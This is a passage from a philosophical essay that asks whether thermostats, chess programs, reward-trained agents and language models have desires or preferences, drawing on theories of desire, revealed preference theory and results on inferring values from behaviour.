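The theory explains how desires and beliefs together produce behaviour, including mistaken behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a version by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a desire disposes its holder to act in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if her beliefs were true. For example, a woman who wants gin might pour herself petrol from a mislabelled bottle because she believes it contains gin. The theory also allows people to recognise desires in creatures whose inner lives they know nothing about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini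 argue that if advanced aliens arrived, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

The best-known counterexample to action-based theories of desire comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson, and Smithies uses it in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who have thoughts and emotions and care a great deal about the local weather. They lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour and have no disposition to behave in any way, but it seems they can still want the sun to come out.

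A defender can say that the Weather Watchers only wish for sunshine, as people sometimes wish they had never been born. But a farmer who longs for rain clearly wants it, and he can't control the weather either. The defender has to say that the farmer would act if someone offered him a way to make rain, whereas the Weather Watchers would not. That difference is real, but it is an odd basis for deciding whether a longing is a desire.

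The example suggests that a being can have desires without any disposition to act. This does not help critics who deny that machines have desires, because they claim that a machine may lack desires even if it is disposed to act.

A thermostat desires a room at 20 degrees on the simple version of the theory, but not on the version with beliefs, because nothing in it represents what switching on the heating will lead to. A chess program does estimate where each move leads, so it wants to win if those estimates count as beliefs. The maze program is harder to classify because it may have learned only which way to turn at each junction, without representing where the turns lead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more lenient and think that even a simple system trained by reward could have beliefs on this theory, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals.

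Their main example is a character in Smallville, a simulated town that the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model runs each character using a written record of what the character has seen, planned and wanted. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and changed the plans to suit them. Although the goal was a sentence in a file, it guided a whole day of varied behaviour, as the action-based theory requires.

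### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

A person can be disposed to act and still seem to lack the corresponding desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio he sees that is off. The man does not want to hear music, the news or anything else. It is hard to believe that he wants the radios to be on. On pleasure-based theories of desire, he lacks this desire because he takes no pleasure in the idea of the radios being on.

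The argument from feeling depends on this kind of theory, which Smithies defends in detail. Older versions held that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe it has come about. Smithies objects that someone can have a desire without this disposition. For example, Charlotte wants to see a game of bossaball again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She would lose interest as soon as she found out either way.

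Smithies's own version replaces belief with imagination. On this view, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure in its absence when one imagines that. The stronger the pleasure, the stronger the desire. The pleasure has to be in the imagined thing itself, so a man whose toes tingle pleasantly whenever he imagines rain does not, for that reason, want it to rain.

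Smithies offers three arguments for this theory, and the first concerns self-knowledge. A host has to ask a guest or watch for signs to find out whether the guest wants another glass of wine, but he can find out whether he wants one himself just by imagining it and noticing how he feels. This is easy to explain if the feeling is the desire. If the desire is instead a disposition to act, the feeling is only evidence of it, and the host seems to need a further step to learn what he wants. This is a good account of how people know many of their desires, but a creature could have desires without being able to know about them.

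The next argument is that desires give people reasons. Someone who likes gin has some reason to order it. Quinn's man, who is merely disposed to turn on radios, has no reason to turn one on, even when he has no reason not to. Smithies holds that pleasure provides the reason because it is a positive evaluation of its object as well as a feeling. Quinn thought the man instead lacked any thought that turning on radios leads to something good. The case shows that a disposition to act is not enough to give someone a reason, but several theories can explain what else is needed.

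Smithies also argues that the theory handles cases that its rival cannot. The Weather Watchers can enjoy imagining sunshine, so they can want it. In another case, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, a madman holds his hand over a flame and feels the same pain as anyone else, but his mind is wired so that pain makes him prolong whatever causes it. He surely wants the pain to stop, although everything he does keeps it going. This case is persuasive support for the claim that feeling something as unpleasant is enough for wanting it to end, but it does not show that every desire involves a feeling.

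The most obvious objection is that people often want things without taking any pleasure in them. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes Bob, who has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer because his car has broken down. Bob seems to want to take the walk, since he wants the beer, but he enjoys neither the walk nor the thought of it. Feldman also describes a follower of Kant who wants to do his duty for its own sake and honestly reports that he gets no pleasure from it.

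Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to be making progress, for example when he finds a way round a parade blocking the road. If he feels nothing even then, he does not want to walk. He walks because he wants beer and believes there is no other way to get it. The Kantian may likewise take some pleasure in doing right without doing it for the pleasure. If he takes none, he has no desire to do his duty and does it only because he believes it is right.

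This last reply makes it harder to use Smithies's theory to argue that machines cannot make decisions. The theory supports something close to the premise that preferring depends on feeling, but it allows the Kantian to act on a belief alone, without any desire to do what he does. If he also weighed his options first, he made a decision without being moved by a felt desire. Someone who accepts the theory can still say that a machine wants nothing, but cannot conclude from this that it has no basis for making decisions.

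The same reasoning applies to Chalmers's Vulcan astronomer as to the Kantian. Smithies agrees that Vulcans feel no pleasure, so on this theory she does not want to map faint galaxies, and some other state must explain why she picks the better site. Likewise, none of the four test cases has a desire unless it can feel. Anyone who accepts unconscious pleasure, as Carruthers does, must examine what the pleasure does inside a system before giving the same answer.

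### Desire as treating something as a reward

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* gives a learning-based theory of desires for things wanted for their own sake. It holds that these desires are brain states that commonly cause impulses and feelings but could exist without them. Such a state is a desire because it treats something as a reward. "Reward" here means an outcome, such as a smile or the taste of sugar, that triggers a certain kind of learning, whereas in machine learning it means a number that the training procedure assigns.

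According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024), the brain's reward system keeps estimating how much reward to expect and how much it is receiving, and the difference is a learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he makes the right step. If his reward system expected 2 units of reward and the smile is worth 5, the signal is 5 − 2 = +3, and Juan becomes more likely to repeat the step. Without the smile, the signal would be 0 − 2 = −2, and he would become less likely to repeat it. On this theory, Juan desires the smile, or the approval it expresses, because his brain treats it as a reward.

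The case for the theory resembles the case for saying that water is H₂O. People could identify water long before chemists discovered what it was made of. "Desire" might likewise refer to whatever causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that people associate with wanting. Schroeder thinks that this common cause is the reward system, which relies on dopamine. The philosopher Fred Dretske had earlier connected desires to the outcomes that drive learning, but he did not offer a complete theory. Pober notes that some neuroscientists question whether the brain circuits Schroeder has in mind compute reward.

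The theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want sunny days, as long as its representations of sunny days drove its learning in the right way. It would be like a Weather Watcher without emotions. Critics find this absurd, but defenders can reply that science often overturns ordinary ideas about what a thing is. *What desires are, and are not* takes a middle position, on which typical desires share a cluster of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own.

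Pober objects that this theory dates some desires too early. Marge has never tasted frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. If a desire is a state that treats something as a reward once it arrives, Marge apparently wanted frog legs before her first bite. Pober therefore identifies desires with the reward the reward system expects. The two accounts also differ on addiction, in which the reward system keeps predicting more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder think this error leaves the addict's real desires unchanged, whereas Pober counts the inflated prediction as part of the desire.

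Machines trained by reward are natural candidates for having desires on either version, because neither requires feeling. Pober describes the reward system by its inputs, computations and outputs, which a computer could in principle reproduce. But it is unclear whether the maze program itself treats the exit as a reward or only its engineers do. Haas (2023) points out in *The Evaluative Mind* that researchers design a machine's reward to communicate what they want it to achieve. Nobody assigns rewards for an animal, so its own mind has to assign reward to things such as the taste of an apple. A defender of machine desires can reply that the training procedure counts as part of the learning system.

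A second difficulty arises when training stops. People keep their desires while they sleep, so Schroeder cannot require a learning signal to be present all the time. He holds that someone with a lasting desire has a brain organised so that representing the desired thing would help to produce a learning signal, and a sleeping person's brain is still organised that way. If engineers copy a maze program's finished policy onto another computer without the training procedure, nothing the copy represents could produce a learning signal. On Schroeder's account, the copy therefore has no desire to reach the exit, however reliably it gets there.

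Pober's version might give a different answer for some machines. After training ends, a program that chooses each turn by estimating future reward still contains something like an expectation of reward, while a program that maps what it sees directly to a turn does not. Butlin, writing about agency rather than desire, argues that a system still acts after training ends because the way it learned continues to explain what it does. On that view, its history matters more than its present ability to learn. A person who could no longer learn from reward would presumably still want lunch, which makes Schroeder's condition look too strict.

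Most language models are in the same position as the copied maze program. An assistant's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. It can adapt to a correction within a conversation, but no reward signal produces that change.

### Desire as what best explains behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. They do not look for a particular state inside the system. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett made this view influential. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many circumstances it covers and how easy it is to use. The assumption that an apple wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it doesn't help us predict when the apple will want to fall. If we assume that a woman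 wants coffee, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the atoms in her body.

On this view, the evidence for what people want is in their behaviour, and using it requires no knowledge of brains. This explains how people in the ancient world could be right about what their neighbours wanted while being wrong about how bodies work.

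Critics object that the theory seems to give desires to thermometers and thermostats, whose behaviour fits a simple story about wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's answer that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this test because "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is as simple as any story about what it wants, and a description of the switch also explains what happens when the switch jams. A chess program probably passes, because its opponent cannot follow millions of calculations but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

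Ned Block's gigantic look-up table is a harder case for Dennett's answer, because it could play exactly the same chess as the program without comparing any moves. Lederman and Mahowald argue that ELIZA, an early chatbot, has no beliefs or desires, because describing it as a look-up table predicts its blunders better. But a perfect table would make no such blunders, and it would be far too large for anyone to look up its moves by hand. The most useful explanation of its moves would still be that it wants to win, so an interpretationist apparently has to accept that it does. Anyone who finds this unbelievable thinks that whether a system has desires also depends on what happens inside it.

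Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have a case for giving language models beliefs, desires and intentions. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students and reads French. Someone who assumes that the model believes what it was told can easily predict this, while predicting it from the model's parameters would be hopelessly complicated. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss a model that invents the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. On a standard theory, a new name refers to a person only if whoever introduces it intends it to. If the invented name really refers to Robespierre, that is some evidence that the model has intentions, though Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that it is conscious.

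Predicting what a model will say about Lu requires beliefs more than desires. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, are a better test of desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents divide a task into parts, write and test code, and change their approach when a plan fails. There are three reasons to doubt that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification, though that is a natural description: the specification came from the user, an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones has no lasting beliefs, and its behaviour reflects several layers of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

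Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that a single desire, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the different outputs. Almost any answer could count as an attempt to please, so the second reply explains something only if it lets observers predict which answer the model will give. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

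### How a preference differs from a desire

A desire concerns a single state of affairs, whereas a preference ranks one option above another. Someone may want to visit her sister this weekend and also want to finish a report, without yet preferring either. One way to derive a preference from desires is to compare their strength. On the action-based theory, the stronger desire is the one she would act on if she believed she could satisfy only one and everything else was equal.

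In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings of "preference". A dog that prefers minced beef to dry food enjoys the beef more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better. A hiring rule that gives preference to some applicants improves their chances, whatever anyone feels or thinks about them. A waiter who asks which dish a diner would prefer only wants to know which one she chooses.

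Hausman argues that preferences in economics are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. A comparative evaluation is a judgement that one option is better than another in some respect, and a total one covers every consideration the agent regards as relevant. Hausman's example is Margaret Thatcher, who might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds while favouring the National Health Service on political ones. Each of those rankings is partial, and she has a preference in the full sense only once she has weighed them against each other. That preference need not be wise or carefully considered, and may rest partly on a whim.

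Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists do not need an explicit definition of this kind. Many economists have instead tied preferences closely to choices.

In the Edge essay's example, choosing between an apple and an orange means comparing how much one expects to enjoy each. This kind of preference obviously involves feeling, and it is plausible that it depends on felt wanting. But a voter who backs a tax that will leave her poorer and no happier also has a preference, and it does not consist in expecting to enjoy the result. Anyone who claims that her preference depends on felt wanting too has to show that her judgement rests on feeling, and Hausman's definition does not require that.

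A chess program's score has some features of a total comparative evaluation, since it ranks the moves and combines everything the program takes into account. The dispute is over whether such a score amounts to a judgement that one move is better. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Haas thinks he was basically right about the older kind of computer. But Haas understands caring as assessing how things are going relative to some goal, and argues that reinforcement learning can help engineers build much of this into machines. An assistant that recommends a restaurant also produces a ranking, but it has a preference in Hausman's sense only if the recommendation comes from some lasting evaluation.

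### Verdicts on the four test cases

The table applies the theories to the four test cases, on the assumption that none of the systems feels anything. It uses the version of the action-based theory that requires beliefs.

| System | Disposition to act | Disposition to feel pleasure | Treating as a reward | Best explanation | Preference as total evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has no beliefs about results | No | No, it does not learn | No, a simpler description works as well | No, it compares no options |
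| Traditional chess program | Yes, if its estimates are beliefs | No | No, unless it learns from results | Yes | Perhaps, but only among moves |
| Maze program trained by reward | Depends on whether it represents where turns lead | No | Perhaps during training, doubtful afterwards | Probably, though the aim may be unclear | Perhaps, if it compares routes |
| Language model acting as an assistant | Depends on how stable its behaviour is | No | Perhaps during training, doubtful afterwards | Disputed | Disputed |

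Only the pleasure-based theory implies that a system without feelings can't have desires. On the other theories, the answer depends on whether the system represents the results of its actions, can still learn from reward, or behaves consistently, and researchers can investigate all of these without knowing whether it is conscious. Only the simplest action-based theory implies that the thermostat has a desire, and that theory already has trouble with stuttering, which people do without wanting to.

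### Whether real goals have to rest on needs

None of these theories includes Boden's condition that real goals depend on needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce, but only as one of many commonplaces that a broad theory of desire might take into account. A creature with this tendency could still have desires that meet no need.

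Humans seem to have many desires that serve no need of their own. The encyclopedia's example is Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. He was not born with this desire, and a victory does not feed or protect him. A mathematician with a few weeks to live may want someone to settle a conjecture after her death, when she will need nothing. If a real goal had to serve a need of the person who has it, neither of these desires would count as one.

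Boden could reply that people have social needs as well as biological ones, and that supporting a team meets Ben's need to belong. But Ben wants the team to win, and he could belong just as well among the supporters of a team that always loses. Boden could also widen "need" to cover whatever a person cares about, but the condition would then exclude nothing, because a chess program could equally be said to need to win.

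A weaker reading is closer to Boden's claim that people accept particular goals in relation to the needs they share. On this reading, a goal does not have to serve a need, but only a creature with needs can have goals. Ben and the mathematician both meet this condition. But the human examples show only that needs and goals occur together. That alone does not make needs part of what a goal is, just as cells are not part of what a goal is merely because every animal known to have goals is made of them.

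Boden's best answer would be to identify something that only needs can contribute. One possibility is that people cannot simply give up their needs. A hungry man cannot decide to stop needing food, so he has to fit his other plans around it, whereas a programmer can make a chess program play to lose by changing a single line. This may explain why human goals are as coherent as they are. But in that case a real goal requires a priority that the system cannot easily drop, and the chess program cannot rewrite that line for itself either.

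## Preferences inferred from choices

Economists once explained choices much as the Edge essay does. They largely agreed that people choose whatever they expect to give them the most pleasure, which they called "utility." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how they abandoned this view. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should work only with rankings. Many of them still took the rankings to describe mental states. In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states.

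If preferences are only patterns of choice, anyone can find out whether a mindless system has them by watching what it chooses.

### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

Samuelson wanted to know how little he had to assume about people's choices to derive the standard theory of consumer demand. According to Guala, in *Preferences*, he needed only one restriction, that a person who chooses batch of goods A over batch B does not also choose B over A. Economists call this the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Samuelson introduced the word "revealed" only in 1948, and some scholars doubt that he ever wanted to remove mental states from the theory.

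The modern version of the axiom covers menus of any length. If a person chooses X from a menu that also contains Y, she must never choose Y without also choosing X from any menu that contains both.

Suppose two customers, Maya and Leo, visit a café on four days when different drinks are available.

| Drinks on offer | Maya chooses | Leo chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Coffee |
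| Tea, juice | Tea | Tea |
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea | Coffee |

Maya's choices satisfy the axiom and yield a ranking, with tea first, coffee second and juice last. Leo's choices violate it. He chose tea over coffee from the first menu and coffee over tea from the last, so no ranking fits both choices.

A customer who takes one drink from each menu can choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only six of these obey the axiom, one for each ranking, so someone who chose at random would pass a quarter of the time. With four drinks there are 11 menus and 20,736 patterns of choice, of which only 24 fit a ranking, so a random chooser would almost always fail. A chooser that followed a simple fixed rule might still pass.

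### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended a strict version of this approach as some of their colleagues turned to psychology and neuroscience. As Dietrich and List (2016) describe it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, this version holds that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices. Two theories that predict the same choices are therefore equivalent, even if they differ in their descriptions of the people making those choices.

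Suppose a neuroscientist discovers that high prices activate a brain region associated with pain. If this leads to a new prediction about what shoppers will buy, economists can test it against actual purchases. If it doesn't, Gul and Pesendorfer would say that the discovery adds nothing to economics. They hold that what happens inside the shopper is irrelevant to the economist's work, though they don't deny that shoppers have minds. This view is reasonable for someone who only has to forecast sales.

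On this account, a mindless system has preferences if its choices are consistent. By this definition, preferring doesn't depend on felt wanting, and the claim that a mindless system prefers nothing is false.

Consistent choices are too weak a test for having preferences. A program that always picks the drink whose name comes first in the alphabet will choose coffee over juice and juice over tea, and it will never break the weak axiom of revealed preference, whatever the menu. A thermostat in a cold room has only two options, on and off, and always selects "on", so its choices cannot conflict. If these systems have preferences, the word no longer marks the difference people were arguing about.

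The definition also doesn't identify what causes a decision. If Maya's preference for tea is only her pattern of choosing tea, it cannot be what makes her choose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies to this charge of circularity by arguing that a theory can explain choices by bringing many of them under one description, without citing their causes. For example, a single ranking of ten drinks settles what someone will choose from 1,013 different menus. This improves our understanding of the choices, but under this definition something other than preference must still produce each one, in people as well as in machines.

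### Schipper's machine

Gul and Pesendorfer also define welfare by choice, so one option is better for a person than another if the person would choose it. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, tests this definition with a thought experiment. An unknown entity in a black box selects x when it could have had y, and observers can see only that choice. By the definition, the entity has maximised its welfare. The observers then learn that the box contains a sophisticated machine. Schipper expects people to feel tricked, because they have just ascribed welfare to a machine.

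Gul and Pesendorfer describe someone who plans a vegetarian lunch but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. Schipper also rewrites this passage with a machine in place of the person. The result reads like science fiction, so economists evidently assume that their choosers are human. Schipper argues that choices alone can never show that a chooser is human.

In Schipper's example, Bob wants to tell from Ann's choices alone whether she is a woman or a robot. He offers her a bet that pays $100 if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers. If she does not ask for it, she gets the opposite bet. An educated person sees at once that two even numbers never add up to an odd one, so she asks for the bet. A robot that searches through the numbers one by one for an exception never finishes, so it never asks. But a cruder robot that says yes to everything would pass the test. Bob could catch that robot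 by swapping the payoffs, but another robot would pass both tests. An engineer can build a machine that reproduces any finite set of human choices.

Schipper also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices obey a given set of consistent axioms. An engineer could take any computer program and build a machine that runs it to the end and only then starts making choices that obey the axioms. The machine obeys the axioms only if the program stops, so a procedure that could check every machine could also determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

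This proof has limited practical importance because it depends on machines that may run forever. If the machine has to choose within a fixed time, a procedure can check its choices, and real chess programs play against a clock. Schipper replies that the theory of choice does not include a time limit, and that a sensible limit would depend on how the machine arrives at its choices, a process that mindless economics leaves out.

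The black box is a stronger objection to defining welfare by choice than to ascribing preferences to machines. Someone can accept that the machine prefers x and still deny that getting x benefits it. Likewise, a woman who gives her savings to flood victims prefers to do so, but she may be worse off afterwards.

### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagined a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the other fruit is an orange. The guest takes nothing when her only options are an apple or nothing, but takes the apple when she could also have an orange. These choices violate the weak axiom, as Leo's did at the café. They still make sense, because she likes apples but does not want to seem greedy.

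Consistency is therefore a poor test of preference. The alphabetical program chooses consistently even though it has no preference among drinks, and the guest fails the test because her preferences concern manners as well as fruit.

One solution is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last piece of fruit is different from taking an apple and leaving an orange, so the guest never reversed her choice. But an observer could make Leo's choices consistent in the same way, by counting coffee from a short menu and coffee from a long menu as different drinks. If observers may redescribe the options however they like, no choices break the axiom, and every system that selects anything counts as having preferences. Observers need to know which differences matter to the chooser, and they cannot learn this from the choices alone.

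Dietrich and List discuss a similar case of Sen's, in which a guest avoids the largest apple on offer. He may value politeness for its own sake, want his host's approval or simply follow a social rule. These explanations could lead to different predictions about what he would do if the host left the room, or what he would say if a friend asked him later. Gul and Pesendorfer can use what he does when the host leaves, since it is another choice, but their approach excludes what he tells the friend.

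### Choices and beliefs

Hausman objects that choices reflect what people believe as well as what they prefer. Guala illustrates this with two men who eat at the same pizzeria, Bella Napoli, despite having opposite preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. Vince believes both are open and prefers Bella Napoli.

An economist who knows what someone believes can infer his preferences from his choices, but she can't infer his beliefs from those choices without already knowing his preferences. The same problem arises with machines. If a delivery robot takes the long way round, its designers may have given the shortcut a low value, or its map may wrongly mark the shortcut as closed.

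*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that the objection shows only that theorists must draw on some mental states to say which options a person is choosing between. They can then still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Tony sees his options as a pizza and a locked door, while Vince sees his as two pizzas, so their identical choices reveal different preferences. The polite guest's choices are also consistent if she sees the last apple as a different option from an apple with an orange beside it.

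Thoma calls this concession a limited mentalism. It makes revealed preference more plausible, but it also makes it harder for a machine to count as having preferences, because the machine's choices reveal them only if there is some fact about how it represents its options. The delivery robot's map might be such a representation, but the thermostat has nothing similar. The robot would not need to feel anything to have preferences in this sense, unless having beliefs requires feeling.

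In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) opposes this and other recent attempts to revive the theory. He takes its core to be the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. A critic of Thoma can ask why mental states should have no part in what a preference is if they may help to determine what the options are.

### Preferences as unobserved states

Dietrich and List think that preferences are real states that nobody observes directly, like electrons. Physicists see the trail an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, but their theory is about the electron. Choices can likewise be evidence of preferences without being the preferences themselves.

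Their argument has three premises. The best theories explain economic decisions using preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that the things their best theories postulate are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally accept that preferences are real.

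A follower of Gul and Pesendorfer could object that a ranking is only a convenient summary of choices and need not correspond to anything in the chooser. Sen's example of the guests is the best answer to this. If one guest declines an apple out of politeness and another to impress the host, their choices may be identical for years, but a summary of those choices leaves out the difference in their motives.

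On this view, making choices is no longer enough for a machine to have preferences, but a machine could still have them. Dietrich and List understand a preference as a state whose role is to motivate action, and they set aside whether having one feels like anything. An internal state that a chess program uses to rank moves might have that role, but researchers would have to study the program to find out.

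The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stricter view, on which humans and perhaps higher animals have preferences as states of mind, while machines, plants and institutions only behave in ways that people can interpret as choosing. Anyone who holds this view has to say which state of mind machines lack. If they say pleasure or felt wanting, they need something like Smithies's theory of desire to support the view, because observations of choice will not support it.

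### Preferences as dispositions

Guala treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and rejects the assumption that they must be either behaviour or states of mind. Calling salt soluble means that it dissolves in water, which people knew long before chemists could explain it. Saying that Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio likewise describes how he would choose in various circumstances, given what he believes. For example, he would go there tonight if he thought it was open, and he might stop going if it raised its prices by five dollars.

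Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, a gut feeling put him off. The second time, his stomach did not react, but he remembered the illness. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala says that Tony had the same preference throughout. If so, a felt reaction was one mechanism that produced the preference, but it was not part of the preference.

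The mechanism need not even be inside a single mind. In another of Guala's examples, a university committee has to choose between three job candidates, and its members rank them as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| B | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| C | Jones | Brown | Smith |

A three-member committee votes on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are circular even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. A person comparing three cars by comfort, speed and price can also form circular preferences by always choosing the car that wins on more counts. The person uses this shortcut to save mental effort, so advice on how to think about cars might help. The committee needs different rules, because its circular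 preferences come from the way it votes.

Both examples would violate the weak axiom if all three options were available together, so Guala requires less consistency than Samuelson. But he does require behaviour to respond to changes in incentives. Biologists have found, for example, that hermit crabs receiving electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala contrasts the crabs' behaviour with a drug habit that no change in price would affect, which the theory of choice could not explain.

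On this view, a robot can have preferences in the same sense as a person or a committee, with circuits and software as their basis. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans." Economists can describe what the robot prefers, whether or not it feels anything, and engineers can explain why it has those preferences.

This standard is easier to meet than Hausman's total comparative evaluation, but it still excludes some systems. An ordinary thermostat shows no sign of trading warmth against anything else, since it will heat a room however much energy that takes. A chess program will give up a knight to force checkmate but not to win a pawn, and it changes its plans when the opponent changes the position. On Guala's account it has preferences, though only about chess. A language model would have them if its choices shifted systematically as the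 advantages and disadvantages of its options changed, which researchers can test.

Dietrich and List would call such states mental because of the role they play, while Guala uses "mental" only for what human psychology studies. The disagreement matters for how economists should work, but neither side says that preferences require experience.

### Values and planning

Even if a system has preferences, its behaviour may not show which ones. A beginner at chess who wants to win but plans badly can make the same losing moves as a father who plans well and is secretly letting his daughter win.

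Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer infers people's values from their behavior. They divide a person into two parts, values and a planner. The values, R, assign a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into a policy, π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

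An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. More observation does not help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

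When several explanations fit, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One of them assigns a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. By this explanation, a smoker who has tried to quit ten times has never made a mistake, because he valued each cigarette when he lit it.

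A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people valued would have to include how far the digits distorted each price.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. Let −R be the values with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of whatever values it receives and then plans as p would. The two reversals cancel out:

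(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour as the original, and its description is about as short.

Suppose a chess program counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and selects the move with the highest expected value. If an attack on the king leads to a win 70 per cent of the time, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 10 per cent, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A second program that counts a loss as +1, a draw as 0 and a win as −1, and selects the move with the lowest expected value, would choose the same moves.

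| Move | Value to the program | Value to its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the king | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Exchange queens | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Retreat the knight | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The program attacks the king because that move has the highest number in its column, +0.6, and its mirror image makes the same move because its number, −0.6, is the lowest. The two play the same move in every position and win the same games, although the first has a preference for winning and plans well, while the second has a preference for losing and plans terribly.

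The same reversal applies to Maya's choices at the café. She may rank tea first and choose the best drink available, or rank juice first and always choose the worst. Revealed preference theory excludes the second possibility by assuming that people choose what they prefer. That assumption is usually sensible, but it doesn't come from Maya's choices.

Reading the program's code doesn't settle the matter. Programmers can write the same procedure as maximising a score or, with a minus sign, as minimising a penalty, and nobody thinks this choice changes what the program wants. A better test is to give the program more time to think, which will probably make it win more often. On the ordinary account, the extra thinking brings the program closer to what it values, whereas on the mirror account it makes the program do worse by its own standards. The ordinary account is much more believable, but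 only to someone who already assumes that thinking harder tends to help the thinker.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot be learned from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. An observer who starts with a few of these assumptions might be able to infer the rest from behaviour.

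The result therefore does not show that machines lack preferences, any more than it shows that people do. But it does make inferring preferences from choices less secure for machines, because people's shared assumptions come from dealing with one another, and a machine may make mistakes that no person would. An observer who wants to know what a machine values needs evidence about how it plans, as well as a record of what it chose.

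## Whether goal-directed behaviour implies preferences

Goal-directed behaviour keeps reaching the same outcome by different routes when circumstances change. For example, a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked might go through the car park instead. Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when disturbed. Dung equates this with having preferences in an undemanding sense. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state it keeps seeking.

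Some AI researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it had a utility function, whatever its builders intended. If they are right, people can know something about the preferences of future machines before observing any of their choices. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, developed it.

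### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

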